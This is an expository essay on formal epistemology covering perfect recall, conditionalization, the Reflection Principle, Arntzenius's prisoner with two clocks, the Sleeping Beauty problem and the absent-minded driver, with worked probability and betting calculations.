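An agent has perfect recall if, whenever (*r*, *m*) ~ (*r*′, *m*′), it has gone through the same sequence of local states by both points, ignoring immediate repetitions. For example, the sequence *s*, *s*, *s*′, *s*, *s* counts as *s*, *s*′, *s*. With perfect recall, the agent's present state fixes its whole past as the agent experienced it.

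Without the deletions, the list would grow by one entry at every step. Two points with the same list would have the same time, and no agent could have perfect recall without also having a clock. With the deletions, an agent can remember everything that has happened to it and have no idea how long any of it took. All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | Perfect recall | No perfect recall |
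| --- | --- | --- |
| **Synchronous** | Bob with the tick | Someone who sees a coin land heads at time 1, and at time 2 knows the time but has forgotten the result |
| **Asynchronous** | Bob without the tick | Someone who watches a traffic light go from red to green to red and retains only the present colour |

Bob without the tick has perfect recall because he never loses any information. At times 0 and 1 he simply has none to lose.

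Synchrony and perfect recall together guarantee a law that neither guarantees alone. In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi worked out which general laws hold in each kind of system, using a language that can express "the agent knows", "at the next moment" and "until". Requiring synchrony alone adds no law, but requiring perfect recall as well adds this one: if an agent knows that something will be true at the next moment, then at the next moment the agent will know that it is true.

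Without the tick, Bob breaks this law. At time 0 he cannot tell whether it is time 0 or time 1, but he knows that either way at least one coin will have been tossed by the next moment. At time 1 a coin has been tossed, but Bob doesn't know it, because for all he can tell it is still time 0. Perfect recall alone guarantees only a weaker law: if Bob knows that something is true now and will be true forever after, he will go on knowing it.

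Perfect recall can require an unlimited number of local states, as Halpern and colleagues note. Synchrony also requires an unlimited number in a run that never ends, because the agent can never be in the same state at two different times. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so it cannot count steps forever.

### When conditionalization works

This model gives a simple account of Maria's difficulty in updating her credences from Thursday to Friday. An agent spreads its credence over the points in its current information set. Its information sets at two successive moments are either identical, in which case nothing changes, or have no points in common, in which case the agent's old credence in every point of the new set is zero.

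Halpern avoids this difficulty by considering only facts about the run, which hold either at all of its points or at none. "The first coin lands heads at some time" is a fact about the run, whereas "a coin has already landed" is not. Suppose each run has a prior probability, and let *R*ₘ be the set of runs that the agent considers possible at time *m*. In a synchronous system with perfect recall, the agent's credence in any fact *U* about the run changes by conditionalization:

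P at time *m* + 1 of *U* = P at time *m* of (*U* | *R*ₘ₊₁).

The proof uses synchrony twice. Because the agent knows the time, its information set contains only one point from each run in *R*ₘ. That point can be assigned the run's whole probability, so the agent's credence in *U* at time *m* is the prior probability of *U* given *R*ₘ. Synchrony also means the agent is never in the same local state twice in one run, so its list of past states grows by exactly one entry at each step.

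If an agent with perfect recall cannot tell *r* from *r*′ at time *m* + 1, its list of past states is the same in both runs. Removing the last entry from each list gives the lists for time *m*, which must also be the same, so the agent could not tell *r* from *r*′ at time *m* either. Every run it considers possible at *m* + 1 is therefore one it considered possible at *m*, which means learning only removes runs, as conditionalization requires.

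For example, suppose the first coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the second is fair. At time 1 Bob's credence that both land heads is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. At time 2 he learns that the first landed heads. This rules out the two runs in which it landed tails, and his credence in two heads becomes 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2.

The theorem fails without perfect recall. The person who sees heads and then forgets it goes from credence 1 in heads to credence 1/2, because a run she had ruled out becomes possible again. If we drop synchrony but keep perfect recall, runs that the agent has ruled out stay ruled out. Halpern proves a version of the theorem for this case, but his version depends on how the agent divides credence when several points in one run look the same, which is disputed.

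### The prisoner with two clocks

In 2003, Frank Arntzenius published a case, which he credited to John Collins, about a prisoner who forgets nothing but doesn't know the time. Unlike Spohn's prisoner, who had to rely on a vague inner sense of time, he has two clocks in his cell, and both run at the correct rate. When he first sees them, clock A reads 6 p.m. and clock B reads 7 p.m. He knows that exactly one of them is right and gives each a credence of 1/2. He also knows that someone has tossed a fair coin to decide whether the light in his cell will go out at midnight (heads) or stay on all night (tails).

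There are four runs, each with probability 1/4. The table shows what is happening in each when clock A reads 11:30 and clock B reads 12:30.

| Run | Right clock | Coin | True time | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | Heads | 11:30 p.m. | On |
| 2 | A | Tails | 11:30 p.m. | On |
| 3 | B | Heads | 12:30 a.m. | Off |
| 4 | B | Tails | 12:30 a.m. | On |

If the prisoner sees these readings and the light is on, he can rule out run 3. The other three runs are equally likely and the coin landed heads in only one of them, so his credence in heads should be 1/3. (Halpern writes 2/3 at one point, which is the credence in tails, but uses 1/3 later.) An hour earlier, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30. It could not yet have been midnight, so the light was on in all four runs and his credence in heads was 1/2.

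No information set here contains two points from the same run, so the dispute about dividing credence within a run doesn't arise. The prisoner has only conditionalized on what he saw, yet his credences seem to violate a principle that conditionalization is supposed to guarantee.

### The Reflection Principle

The principle, as van Fraassen (1995) states it in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, is that a person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may have about it at a given later time. His example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news, even though his own procedures guarantee that the morning forecast will be below 20 per cent, whatever data come in overnight. Even before we know whether it rains, we can tell that something is wrong with how he makes his forecasts.

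For precise credences there is a stronger form, which van Fraassen first proposed in 1984. If P is the agent's present credence and Pₜ its credence at a later time *t*, then

P(*A* | Pₜ(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

An agent's present credence in rain, conditional on her having credence 0.8 in rain tomorrow, should be 0.8. It follows that her present credence should equal the average of her possible later credences, each weighted by how likely she is to have it. Spohn (2023) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti's 1937 work and describes a reading on which the agent treats her later self as an expert.

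An agent who conditionalizes seems bound to satisfy Reflection. Van Fraassen argues that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will turn up. By probability theory, her present credence in *A* is then a weighted average of her credences given each piece of evidence. Briggs also derives a qualified version of Reflection from the probability calculus, with idealizing assumptions about how the agent will conditionalize in future.

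Forgetting can make the opinion someone expects to have later differ from the one he has now. In an example by William Talbott, a man is sure that he had a croissant for breakfast today, but expects that a year from now he will think it unlikely that he had one on this particular day. Van Fraassen replies that in a year the man should have no definite opinion about that day, and that a completely vague opinion cannot conflict with his present one. Van Fraassen also doesn't count what someone says under hypnosis or torture as that person's own opinion. Neither defence applies to the prisoner, who forgets nothing, stays rational and has precise credences all night.

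Arntzenius's objection is about the prisoner's credence in heads when the true time is 11:30. If clock A is right, clock A will read 11:30 and clock B 12:30, the light will be on, and his credence will be 1/3. If clock B is right, clock A will read 10:30 and clock B 11:30, and his credence will be 1/2. The average of these two credences is 5/12. He knows all this at the start of the evening, but his credence in heads is then 1/2, as it should be for a fair coin.

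The conditional form fails too. His 11:30 credence in heads will be 1/3 only if clock A is right. Which clock is right has nothing to do with the coin, so even supposing that he will have that credence, his credence in heads now is 1/2. His beliefs about the clocks look even odder, because if A is right, he will have credence 1/3 at 11:30 that B is right. But supposing now that he will have that credence, he is certain that B is wrong.

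The guarantee fails because his possible evidence at 11:30 doesn't partition the runs. At 11:30 he will see either "10:30 and 11:30, light on" or "11:30 and 12:30, light on", but not both. Over the whole night, however, he is certain to see the first and has a 3/4 chance of also seeing the second, so both can occur in the same run.

Van Fraassen's derivation of the stronger form fails at the step where he assumes that the agent will know, at the later time, what its opinion then is. The prisoner knows that his present credence in heads is 1/3, but not that this is his credence *at 11:30*. Consider a bet on heads that is called off unless his credence at 11:30 is 1/3. If the bet is on, he gains 2/3 if the coin landed heads and loses 1/3 if it landed tails. The derivation requires this bet to have an expected value of 0 at 11:30. When he sees 11:30 and 12:30 with the light on, its expected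 value is (2/3 − 1/3 + 0)/3 = 1/9. The 0 in the sum comes from run 4, where it is 12:30 and his credence at 11:30 was 1/2.

### Which later self should he trust?

Halpern replies that the weaker form of Reflection survives, since 1/2 lies within the range from 1/3 to 1/2. He proves that with perfect recall, and with each run's probability kept whole, an agent's present credences about the run are always a weighted average of its possible credences at a later time. Here the credence of 1/2 gets weight 1 and the credence of 1/3 gets weight 0. He grants that these weights look strange, but says our intuitions come from synchronous cases, in which the weights are the probabilities of getting each piece of evidence.

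This reply is correct but doesn't help much. All the weight goes to a state in which the prisoner has learned nothing about the coin yet, so naturally he agrees with himself there.

The other reply is better. Halpern says the prisoner should trust every later belief he is aware of having, but cannot tell when he has his 11:30 beliefs because he doesn't know when it is 11:30. Halpern credits essentially the same point to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Stopping to reflect* (2016, first published in 2004), which considers agents for whom "later" is not a stopping time. A stopping time is roughly a time the agent can recognise when it comes.

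We can test this by describing the prisoner's later credences in ways he will recognise. When clock A reads 11:30, the light will be on with probability 3/4, giving him credence 1/3 in heads, or off with probability 1/4, giving him credence 1. His expected credence is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. When clock B reads 11:30, the light is certain to be on and his credence in heads will be 1/2. Reflection holds for both descriptions, even though one of these moments must be 11:30.

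We need something like this restriction anyway, even if it might look like a device for saving the principle. Nobody should defer to the opinion she will have on the last occasion when she is wrong about the weather, however rational she is that day, because that description contains information her later self lacks. The description "at 11:30" also contains information the prisoner lacks at that time. His credence drops to 1/3 only because, for all he knows, it might already be past midnight, in which case the light would be evidence of tails. Describing him as he is at 11:30 rules out that possibility.

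How general the restriction should be is less clear. Anna Mahtani argues that we should not defer to a trusted person under a description that the person would not apply to themselves. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) objects that this makes the principle more complex and that the problem cases have simpler solutions. In the prisoner case, requiring the possible evidence to form a partition would solve the problem just as well.

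A bookmaker could exploit the prisoner by selling him a bet and later buying it back. At the start of the evening, the prisoner pays $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. At 11:30 true time, the bookmaker offers to buy it back at whatever price the prisoner then considers fair. If clock B is right, that price is $0.50 and he breaks even. If clock A is right, it is about $0.33 and he loses about $0.17. So he can lose on the two trades but never gain. This works only if the bookmaker knows the true time and the prisoner doesn't know that the visit always comes at 11:30. If he knew, he could infer the time from the visit, his credence in heads would return to 1/2, and he would ask for $0.50. Halpern and Mark Tuttle had argued in 1993 that probabilities make no sense until we say what the person on the other side of the bet knows.

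### A small change to the story

Halpern then changes the case slightly, so that clock A gives the true time and the prisoner knows that it does. If the coin landed heads, the light will go out when the jailer's clock reads midnight. The jailer's clock agrees with either A or B, and the prisoner gives each a credence of 1/2. There are still four equally likely runs, and in each the prisoner sees the same things as in the original case. But he now always knows the time, so the system is synchronous. At 11:30 his credence in heads is 1/3 if the light is on and 1 if it is off. The light is on with probability 3/4 and off with probability 1/4, so his expected credence is 1/2 and the puzzle no longer arises.

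The problem reappears if we ask what the prisoner's credence will be when the jailer's clock reads 11:30. It will be 1/3 if that clock agrees with A and 1/2 if it agrees with B, so the average is again 5/12. But this no longer looks like a paradox, because nobody would expect him to defer to the credence he will have at a moment picked out by a clock he cannot see. I think this is good evidence for Halpern's diagnosis.

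 The trouble comes from describing a moment in a way the agent cannot recognise, whether or not the description uses the true time.

The original case also becomes synchronous, without changing the story, if we count time from the moment the prisoner first sees the clocks. Both clocks run perfectly, so he always knows how long he has been watching them, but he doesn't know at what point in that count the jailer's midnight falls. An agent in his position, with perfect recall and a reliable count of its own steps, can update its credences about the run by conditionalization even if it never learns the date.

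## How should credence be divided among moments that look the same?

Sleeping Beauty is the smallest case in which someone must divide one run's probability among several points within that run, which the prisoner with two clocks never had to do. On Sunday, researchers explain the plan to Beauty and put her to sleep. Then they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on both days, and after the Monday waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. All the wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes up, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

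The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the problem in 1997, described two answers and chose neither. Elga (2000) brought it into philosophy in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, which begins with a quick argument for each answer. The first is that Beauty knew all along that she would wake up, so she learns nothing by waking and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. The second is that if the researchers repeat the experiment many times, only about a third of the wakings will follow heads, so her credence should be 1/3. People who answer 1/2 are called halfers, and people who answer 1/3 are called thirders. According to Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, most published positions are thirder positions.

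In Halpern's simplest model there are two runs, one for heads and one for tails. Beauty's information set on waking contains one point from the heads run and two from the tails run. Game theorists call it absentmindedness when one run passes through the same information set more than once. Absentmindedness does not require forgetting, since the same three points could describe someone who stays awake and remembers everything but has no sense of time, and who hears that the experiment is over after one round if the coin landed heads and after two if it landed tails.

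### Counting runs and counting points

Halpern formalises two rules for turning the probabilities of runs into credences about points. Under the run rule, which he and Mark Tuttle proposed in 1993, each run keeps its probability, and the agent divides it among that run's points in the information set. Beauty's single heads waking gets 1/2, and her two tails wakings share the other 1/2. Halpern and Tuttle left open how to divide it between them, but an equal split is natural. Under the point rule, which generalises Elga's answer, every point starts with the full probability of its run. Beauty's three wakings start with 1/2 each, and dividing by their total of 3/2 gives each a credence of 1/3.

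| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, given that it is Monday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Run rule** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| **Point rule** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In general, let Pr(*r*) be the probability of a run *r*, and let *n*(*r*) be the number of its points in the information set. Then the agent's credence that *r* is the actual run is

run rule: Pr(*r*) / the sum of Pr(*r*′)

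point rule: Pr(*r*) · *n*(*r*) / the sum of Pr(*r*′) · *n*(*r*′),

where both sums cover every run that passes through the set. If the coin lands heads with probability *b*, the run rule leaves Beauty's credence in heads at *b*, and the point rule changes it to *b* / (*b* + 2(1 − *b*)), which is *b*/(2 − *b*).

If *n* is the same for every possible run, it cancels out and the rules give the same credences. They give different credences when *n* varies between possible runs, because the point rule shifts credence towards runs with more points. In a synchronous system *n* is always 1, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

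### What each rule gives up

Halpern's theorems about conditionalization and the weaker form of Reflection apply to agents with perfect recall who follow the run rule. Beauty has perfect recall in his simplest model, because she sleeps between the model's points and her waking state repeats. Waking up doesn't rule out either run, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

The point rule breaks both principles. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 however the coin lands, and on Sunday she already knows that it will. Elga accepted this and presented the case as a counterexample to Reflection, crediting the observation to Ned Hall. Elga thought the change was rational because what day it is has become relevant to how the coin landed. If Beauty had been unsure on Sunday whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, finding out would not have changed her credence in heads. When she wakes, her credence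 in heads is 1/2 conditional on its being Monday and 0 conditional on its being Tuesday, so any positive credence in Tuesday brings her overall credence in heads below 1/2.

A thirder can partly excuse the violation in the same way as in the prisoner's case. Beauty cannot recognise the moment described by "my credence on Monday" when it comes. She can recognise "my credence when they wake me", but that description may fit two moments in one run, so it doesn't pick out a single later self for her to trust. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds that it seems wrong to consider Monday without Tuesday. If Beauty could notice in her sleep that nobody had woken her on Tuesday, she would be certain of heads. Her average credence in heads over the four combinations of day and outcome would then be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is her Sunday credence.

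A more extreme version is harder for thirders to accept. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.99, but tails brings 9,900 wakings instead of two. The point rule gives tails a weight of 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 against 0.99 for heads, so Beauty wakes up 99 per cent sure of tails. This matches the proportion of wakings that follow tails, since 10,000 experiments would produce about 990,000 tails wakings and 9,900 heads wakings. But the coin lands heads in about 99 experiments out of 100, and in each of those Beauty wakes once and is almost certain, wrongly, that it landed tails.

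The run rule also gives an odd result, shown in the last column of the table. Beauty's credence in heads, given that it is Monday, should be 2/3, even if the researchers don't toss the coin until Monday night.

### If she learns that it is Monday

Elga argued that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learns that the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday feel exactly alike and fit the same facts about the world, so she should find them equally likely. If she learns instead that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the fair coin after waking her that day. So heads-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Monday, which is as likely as tails-and-Tuesday, and each has credence 1/3. The argument about Monday is enough to exclude 1/2, because if the two Monday possibilities are equally likely, heads can have credence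 1/2 only if Tuesday has credence 0.

Halpern objects that Elga treats the probability of heads *given that it is Monday* as though it were the probability of heads *after learning that it is Monday*. To separate them, he adds runs in which the researchers sometimes tell Beauty the day as they wake her on Monday. If they tell her, the run rule gives heads 1/2, as Elga wants. If they don't, her credence in heads given that it is Monday is still 2/3. (Halpern says that her overall credence in heads is then 1/2. It is in fact slightly lower, because she may have heard the day on Monday, forgotten it and woken again on Tuesday. If the chance of being told is *a*, the run rule gives (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a*).)

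A halfer has two options when Beauty, already awake, hears that it is Monday. Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, kept conditionalization. The news eliminates a tails possibility and no heads possibility, so her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This is hard to believe of a fair coin. As Conitzer reports, Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed that it also leaves Beauty open to a very simple Dutch book. On Sunday she will pay $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 on tails. On Monday, once she knows the day, she will pay about $0.67 for a bet that pays $1 on heads. She has then spent about $1.17 to receive exactly $1, whichever way the coin lands. The bookmaker needs no secret knowledge, since Beauty knows what day it is when she makes each bet.

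The other option, known as double halfing, is to keep 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday. Ackermans lists Bostrom (*Sleeping beauty and self-location*, 2007), Meacham and others among its defenders. The run rule gives this answer if we apply it afresh to each information set, because hearing "Monday" rules out neither run. Draper and Pust's bets can't hurt this Beauty, but her credences within a single morning are now inconsistent with each other. If she splits her credence in tails equally between Monday and Tuesday, she is 3/4 confident that it is Monday. She expects to have credence 1/2 in heads if she hears "Monday" and 0 if she hears "Tuesday", which gives a weighted average of 3/8, but her present credence is 1/2.

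Conitzer's example makes the problem worse. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both days, again making her forget Monday. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which coin she is looking at. Suppose she sees heads. Seeing one fair coin surely gives her no evidence about whether the two match, so her credence that they match should be 1/2. But under the run rule, she can rule out only the run with two tails. Three equally likely runs remain, and the coins match in one of them, so her credence drops to 1/3. The same happens if she sees tails. If the researchers then tell her the day, her credence goes back to 1/2 whichever day it is. She knows this beforehand, and she neither sleeps nor forgets anything in between.

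The point rule gives 1/2 throughout, because two of the four wakings at which Beauty sees heads are in the run where both coins landed heads. Halpern's theorem about Reflection is not refuted, because it requires perfect recall, which Beauty lacks here. She could see heads and then tails, or tails and then heads, so her state on waking no longer fixes her past. The theorem therefore guarantees that the run rule satisfies Reflection in the original problem but not in this slight variation, which is a serious weakness in a general rule.

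Conitzer considers a repair in which Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings in the actual run. Seeing heads is then certain if both coins landed heads and has probability 1/2 if only one did, so her credence that they match is (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. But if the researchers don't wake her on days when that day's coin landed tails, she sees heads at every waking, and the same rule gives 1/3. The rule therefore makes her credence on seeing heads depend on whether the researchers would have woken her if the coin had landed tails.

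### Does waking up teach her anything?

Both kinds of halfer rely on the claim that Beauty learns nothing relevant by waking, and the arithmetic seems to support them. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of 1/2, uses Bayes' theorem to argue that because waking has probability 1 if the coin lands heads, conditionalizing on it leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. It argues that any other answer would require supposing that Beauty might sleep throughout if the coin lands heads, which contradicts the story.

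Spohn replies that she learns "I am awake now", which is different from "I am awake at some time". She was certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once. But just before the researchers wake her, she should allow that it might be Tuesday after heads, in which case she would go on sleeping. If all four combinations of day and outcome have credence 1/4 at that moment, learning that she is awake eliminates one and raises the other three to 1/3 each. Spohn himself calls the step from Sunday to that moment "fishy", and it is the weak point of his defence because a sleeping person may have no credences at all.

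Some recent arguments try to avoid using those credences. In *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024), an outsider called Prince Probability visits Beauty and finds her awake. Suppose he was equally likely to visit on either day and doesn't know which day it is. He would find her awake half the time after heads and always after tails, so his credence in heads should fall to 1/3. He and Beauty can share everything they know, so it would be odd if she disagreed with him. Halfers can answer that the Prince, unlike Beauty herself, might have found her asleep.

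Ackermans instead gives Sleeping Beauty a lucid dream each morning. While dreaming, she knows the plan and that she is asleep, but not which day it is. By the halfers' own principle, her credence in heads is still 1/2, because nothing relevant has happened since Sunday. Part of that credence must go to heads-and-Tuesday. Waking up rules out heads-and-Tuesday but none of the tails possibilities, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she thought the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, it falls to exactly 1/3.

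Ackermans argues that Beauty can conditionalize on being awake even though she could never have learned that she was not. Suppose you have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin, and unless it is 1 June, heads will kill you within five seconds. If you are still alive after five seconds, you should be about 97 per cent confident of tails, although you could never have observed your own death. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the halfers' answer about the Prince. A halfer can still insist that the original Beauty has no dreams. But she could work out what she would have believed on waking from one, and since the dream carries no information about the coin, it is hard to see why she should believe anything different without it.

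### Bets per waking and bets per experiment

Betting was supposed to give a more practical test. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers, which Halpern presents as follows. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she pays $10 for a bet that pays $20 if it landed heads. Her credence in heads is always 1/2, so she considers every bet fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. She loses $5 overall in both cases, and the bookmaker uses no information that she lacks.

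Halpern then reverses the argument to target thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that pays $30 on *heads*. On waking, she pays $20 for a bet that pays $30 on tails, but this bet counts only once per experiment, even if she takes it twice. A thirder has credence 2/3 in tails, and 2/3 of $30 is $20, so the price seems fair to her. She again loses $5 however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she wins $15 on the first bet and loses $20 on the second. If it lands tails, she loses $15 on the first and wins $10 on the second.

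Both Dutch books depend on Beauty valuing each bet separately. A halfer who takes into account that she will lose Hitchcock's waking bet twice after tails will value the whole arrangement at 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5 and refuse it. A thirder can refuse Halpern's bet by counting only half of the single $10 gain at each tails waking, which makes the bet worth 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $5, or about −$3.33. Whether an agent should reason about its other waking in this way depends on its decision theory, and *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) notes that evidential decision theory has seemed to offer halfers a way to avoid the Dutch book.

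The same ambiguity affects the argument from frequencies. In 1,000 experiments the coin lands heads about 500 times, which is half of the experiments but a third of the roughly 1,500 wakings. In a synchronous system the two ways of counting always agree. If Beauty gets $1 for each correct answer, she should guess "tails", which earns an average of $1 per experiment, against $0.50 for "heads". If a correct answer pays only once per experiment, she has no reason to prefer either.

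Halpern also considers a bet that the researchers offer at only one waking. If they choose that waking at random after tails and Beauty knows this, even a thirder should become indifferent. The offer was certain after heads and had probability 1/2 at each tails waking, so receiving it raises her credence in heads back to 1/2.

A recent result appears to favour thirders more decisively. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, criticises the usual Dutch books for ignoring the size of each bet relative to Beauty's wealth. His Beauty stakes fractions of her wealth and accepts a bet only if it would make her wealth grow in the long run. He proves that she is open to a Dutch book if she is a halfer but not if she is a thirder. For example, a halfer will accept a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs slightly over a third of it on heads. At each waking, she will then accept a bet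 that increases her wealth by half on heads and costs slightly under a third of it on tails. After heads she has slightly less than she started with, and after tails, when she takes the waking bet twice, she has about 8/9 of it.

However, the waking bet in this proof settles at every waking, so it has the same bias as Hitchcock's. Abramowitz also shows that Beauty should stake a third of her wealth on tails each time she wakes, whether she plans on Sunday with credence 1/2 in tails and counts two bets after tails, or decides on waking with credence 2/3 and counts one. Her best bets therefore can't show which credence she has.

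### Accuracy and the best plan

Perhaps we should ignore money and ask which credence would be most accurate. Suppose Beauty plans on Sunday to have credence *x* in heads whenever she wakes, and each waking carries a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the coin landed heads and *x*² if it landed tails. If we add the penalties from the two tails wakings, the expected total is 1/2 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/2 × 2*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 1/3. If we average them instead, the 2 disappears and the best value is 1/2. *Sleeping Beauty*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, extends this result to every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which anyone with a given set of credences expects those credences to score best.

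In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) favours averaging over adding. The pushing rule worked for the coma patient but fails for Beauty. On Sunday she is certain that her next waking will be on Monday, so the rule would make her certain on waking that it is Monday, even when the coin has landed tails and it is Tuesday. Schwarz therefore looks for the best plan she can carry out. To decide between adding and averaging, he imagines a man whom a machine will scan, destroy and recreate overnight, on one moon if a coin lands heads and on two if it lands tails. Adding would raise the man's credence in tails to 2/3, although he forgets nothing and learns nothing unexpected. Schwarz thinks it should stay at 1/2.

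Averaging gives Beauty a credence in heads of 1/2 on waking and then, as in Lewis's view, 2/3 on hearing that it is Monday. But Schwarz agrees with thirders that her evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. He suspects that thirders and halfers have been answering different questions, one about what her present evidence supports and the other about how her beliefs should develop from those she held on Sunday.

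This is a plausible diagnosis of the dispute, but Ackermans shows that the averaging rule's answer changes with what Beauty will later remember. Schwarz assumes that she loses her memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version she loses it either way, so after heads she will also wake on Wednesday with only Sunday's beliefs to update. That adds another moment to the average, and the recommended credence in heads becomes 1/3. In Elga's version she loses her memory after every waking, and the recommended credence becomes 3/7. What she will remember on Wednesday should not matter to her on Monday, when she knows that it isn't Wednesday. Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over moments that Beauty cannot tell apart, which gives 1/2 in all three versions. But a dream that has nothing to do with the coin can still change her credence. If she has a lucid dream before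 each waking, the repaired rule gives her credence 1/2 in heads during the dream, and conditionalizing on being awake then lowers it to 1/3.

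## How should an agent choose when it may face the same choice twice without knowing?

Sleeping Beauty's bets were hard to price because their value depended on what she did at another waking, but her choices could not change how often she woke. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver whose choice at one exit determines whether he reaches the next. When he evaluates an action, he must decide whether to assume he would do the same at the other exit.

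### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads into a dangerous district, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he will spend the night in a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. Both exits therefore belong to one information set, and his policy has to be the same at both.

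Without some random element in his policy, he can never get home. "Always exit" pays 0 and "always continue" pays 1. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he does better, with an average of 1.25. In general, let *p* be the probability that he continues at an exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he ends up at the motel with probability *p*². Seen from the bar, the policy is worth

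4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this function is 4 − 6*p*, so the best value of *p* is 2/3, and the policy is then worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit, as he knew he would. If he follows his policy, he arrives at the second exit two-thirds as often as at the first, so by the point rule his credence that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he asks which *p* would be best from here on, at this exit and at any later one. If he is at the first exit, the answer is still worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is

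3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 8/5 + 6/5 *p* − 9/5 *p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. He expects 9/5 if he switches to 1/3 and only 8/5 if he keeps to 2/3. Yet a driver who uses 1/3 at both exits averages 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is less than the 4/3 he would have had from the original plan.

People often abandon plans because their tastes change or they learn something. Piccione and Rubinstein called the driver's case a paradox because neither has happened to him. The run rule doesn't remove the paradox, since it gives him credence 2/3 that he is at the first exit, and the best *p* from there on is then 5/12. Under the point rule, the only policy he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth just 32/27, or about 1.19.

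The version in which the driver cannot randomise is just as awkward. Having planned to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2 and continuing is worth 1. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he can't have got past the first exit, so he must be there now, and exiting is worth 0.

### Changing one act or changing both

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, answered that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not conflict. At an exit, the driver determines what he does there and nothing else. He has no control over the other exit, because he isn't at it, though he should expect to reason there as he reasons here. So he should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at *p* = 2/3 and vary only the present act:

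exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Any other policy would give him a reason to depart from it. If he expects to continue with probability *p*, exiting is worth 4*p*/(1 + *p*) and continuing is worth (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*). Continuing is better when *p* is below 2/3, and exiting is better when *p* is above 2/3.

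It remains odd that the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 at an exit, although he knew he would reach one. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that at an exit he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to give up the trip, which he would have thought fair in the bar. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, treat this as a fact about probability that has nothing to do with choice. For example, a passenger may be in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each exit. Before the trip, the chance of ending up at the motel is 1/4. At an exit, the passenger's credence that it is the first is 2/3, so their credence that they will end up at the motel is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. This is the same kind of change as Beauty's move from 1/2 to 1/3, and anyone who accepts the point rule has to accept it.

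Piccione and Rubinstein had already done the 8/5 calculation, but they didn't think it settled the matter. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they replied to several commentators and asked why the driver should regard a change in his present act as a one-off, with no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. Itzhak Gilboa had proposed replacing the driver with two agents, either of whom might act first, and each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is again *p* = 2/3. In another equilibrium, which no absent-minded driver can achieve, one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. Halpern had suggested that a driver who reconsiders his plan should assume that he is at the first exit, since he would have reconsidered at the first opportunity. Piccione and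 Rubinstein objected that a driver who reconsiders and then confirms his plan could equally well be at the second.

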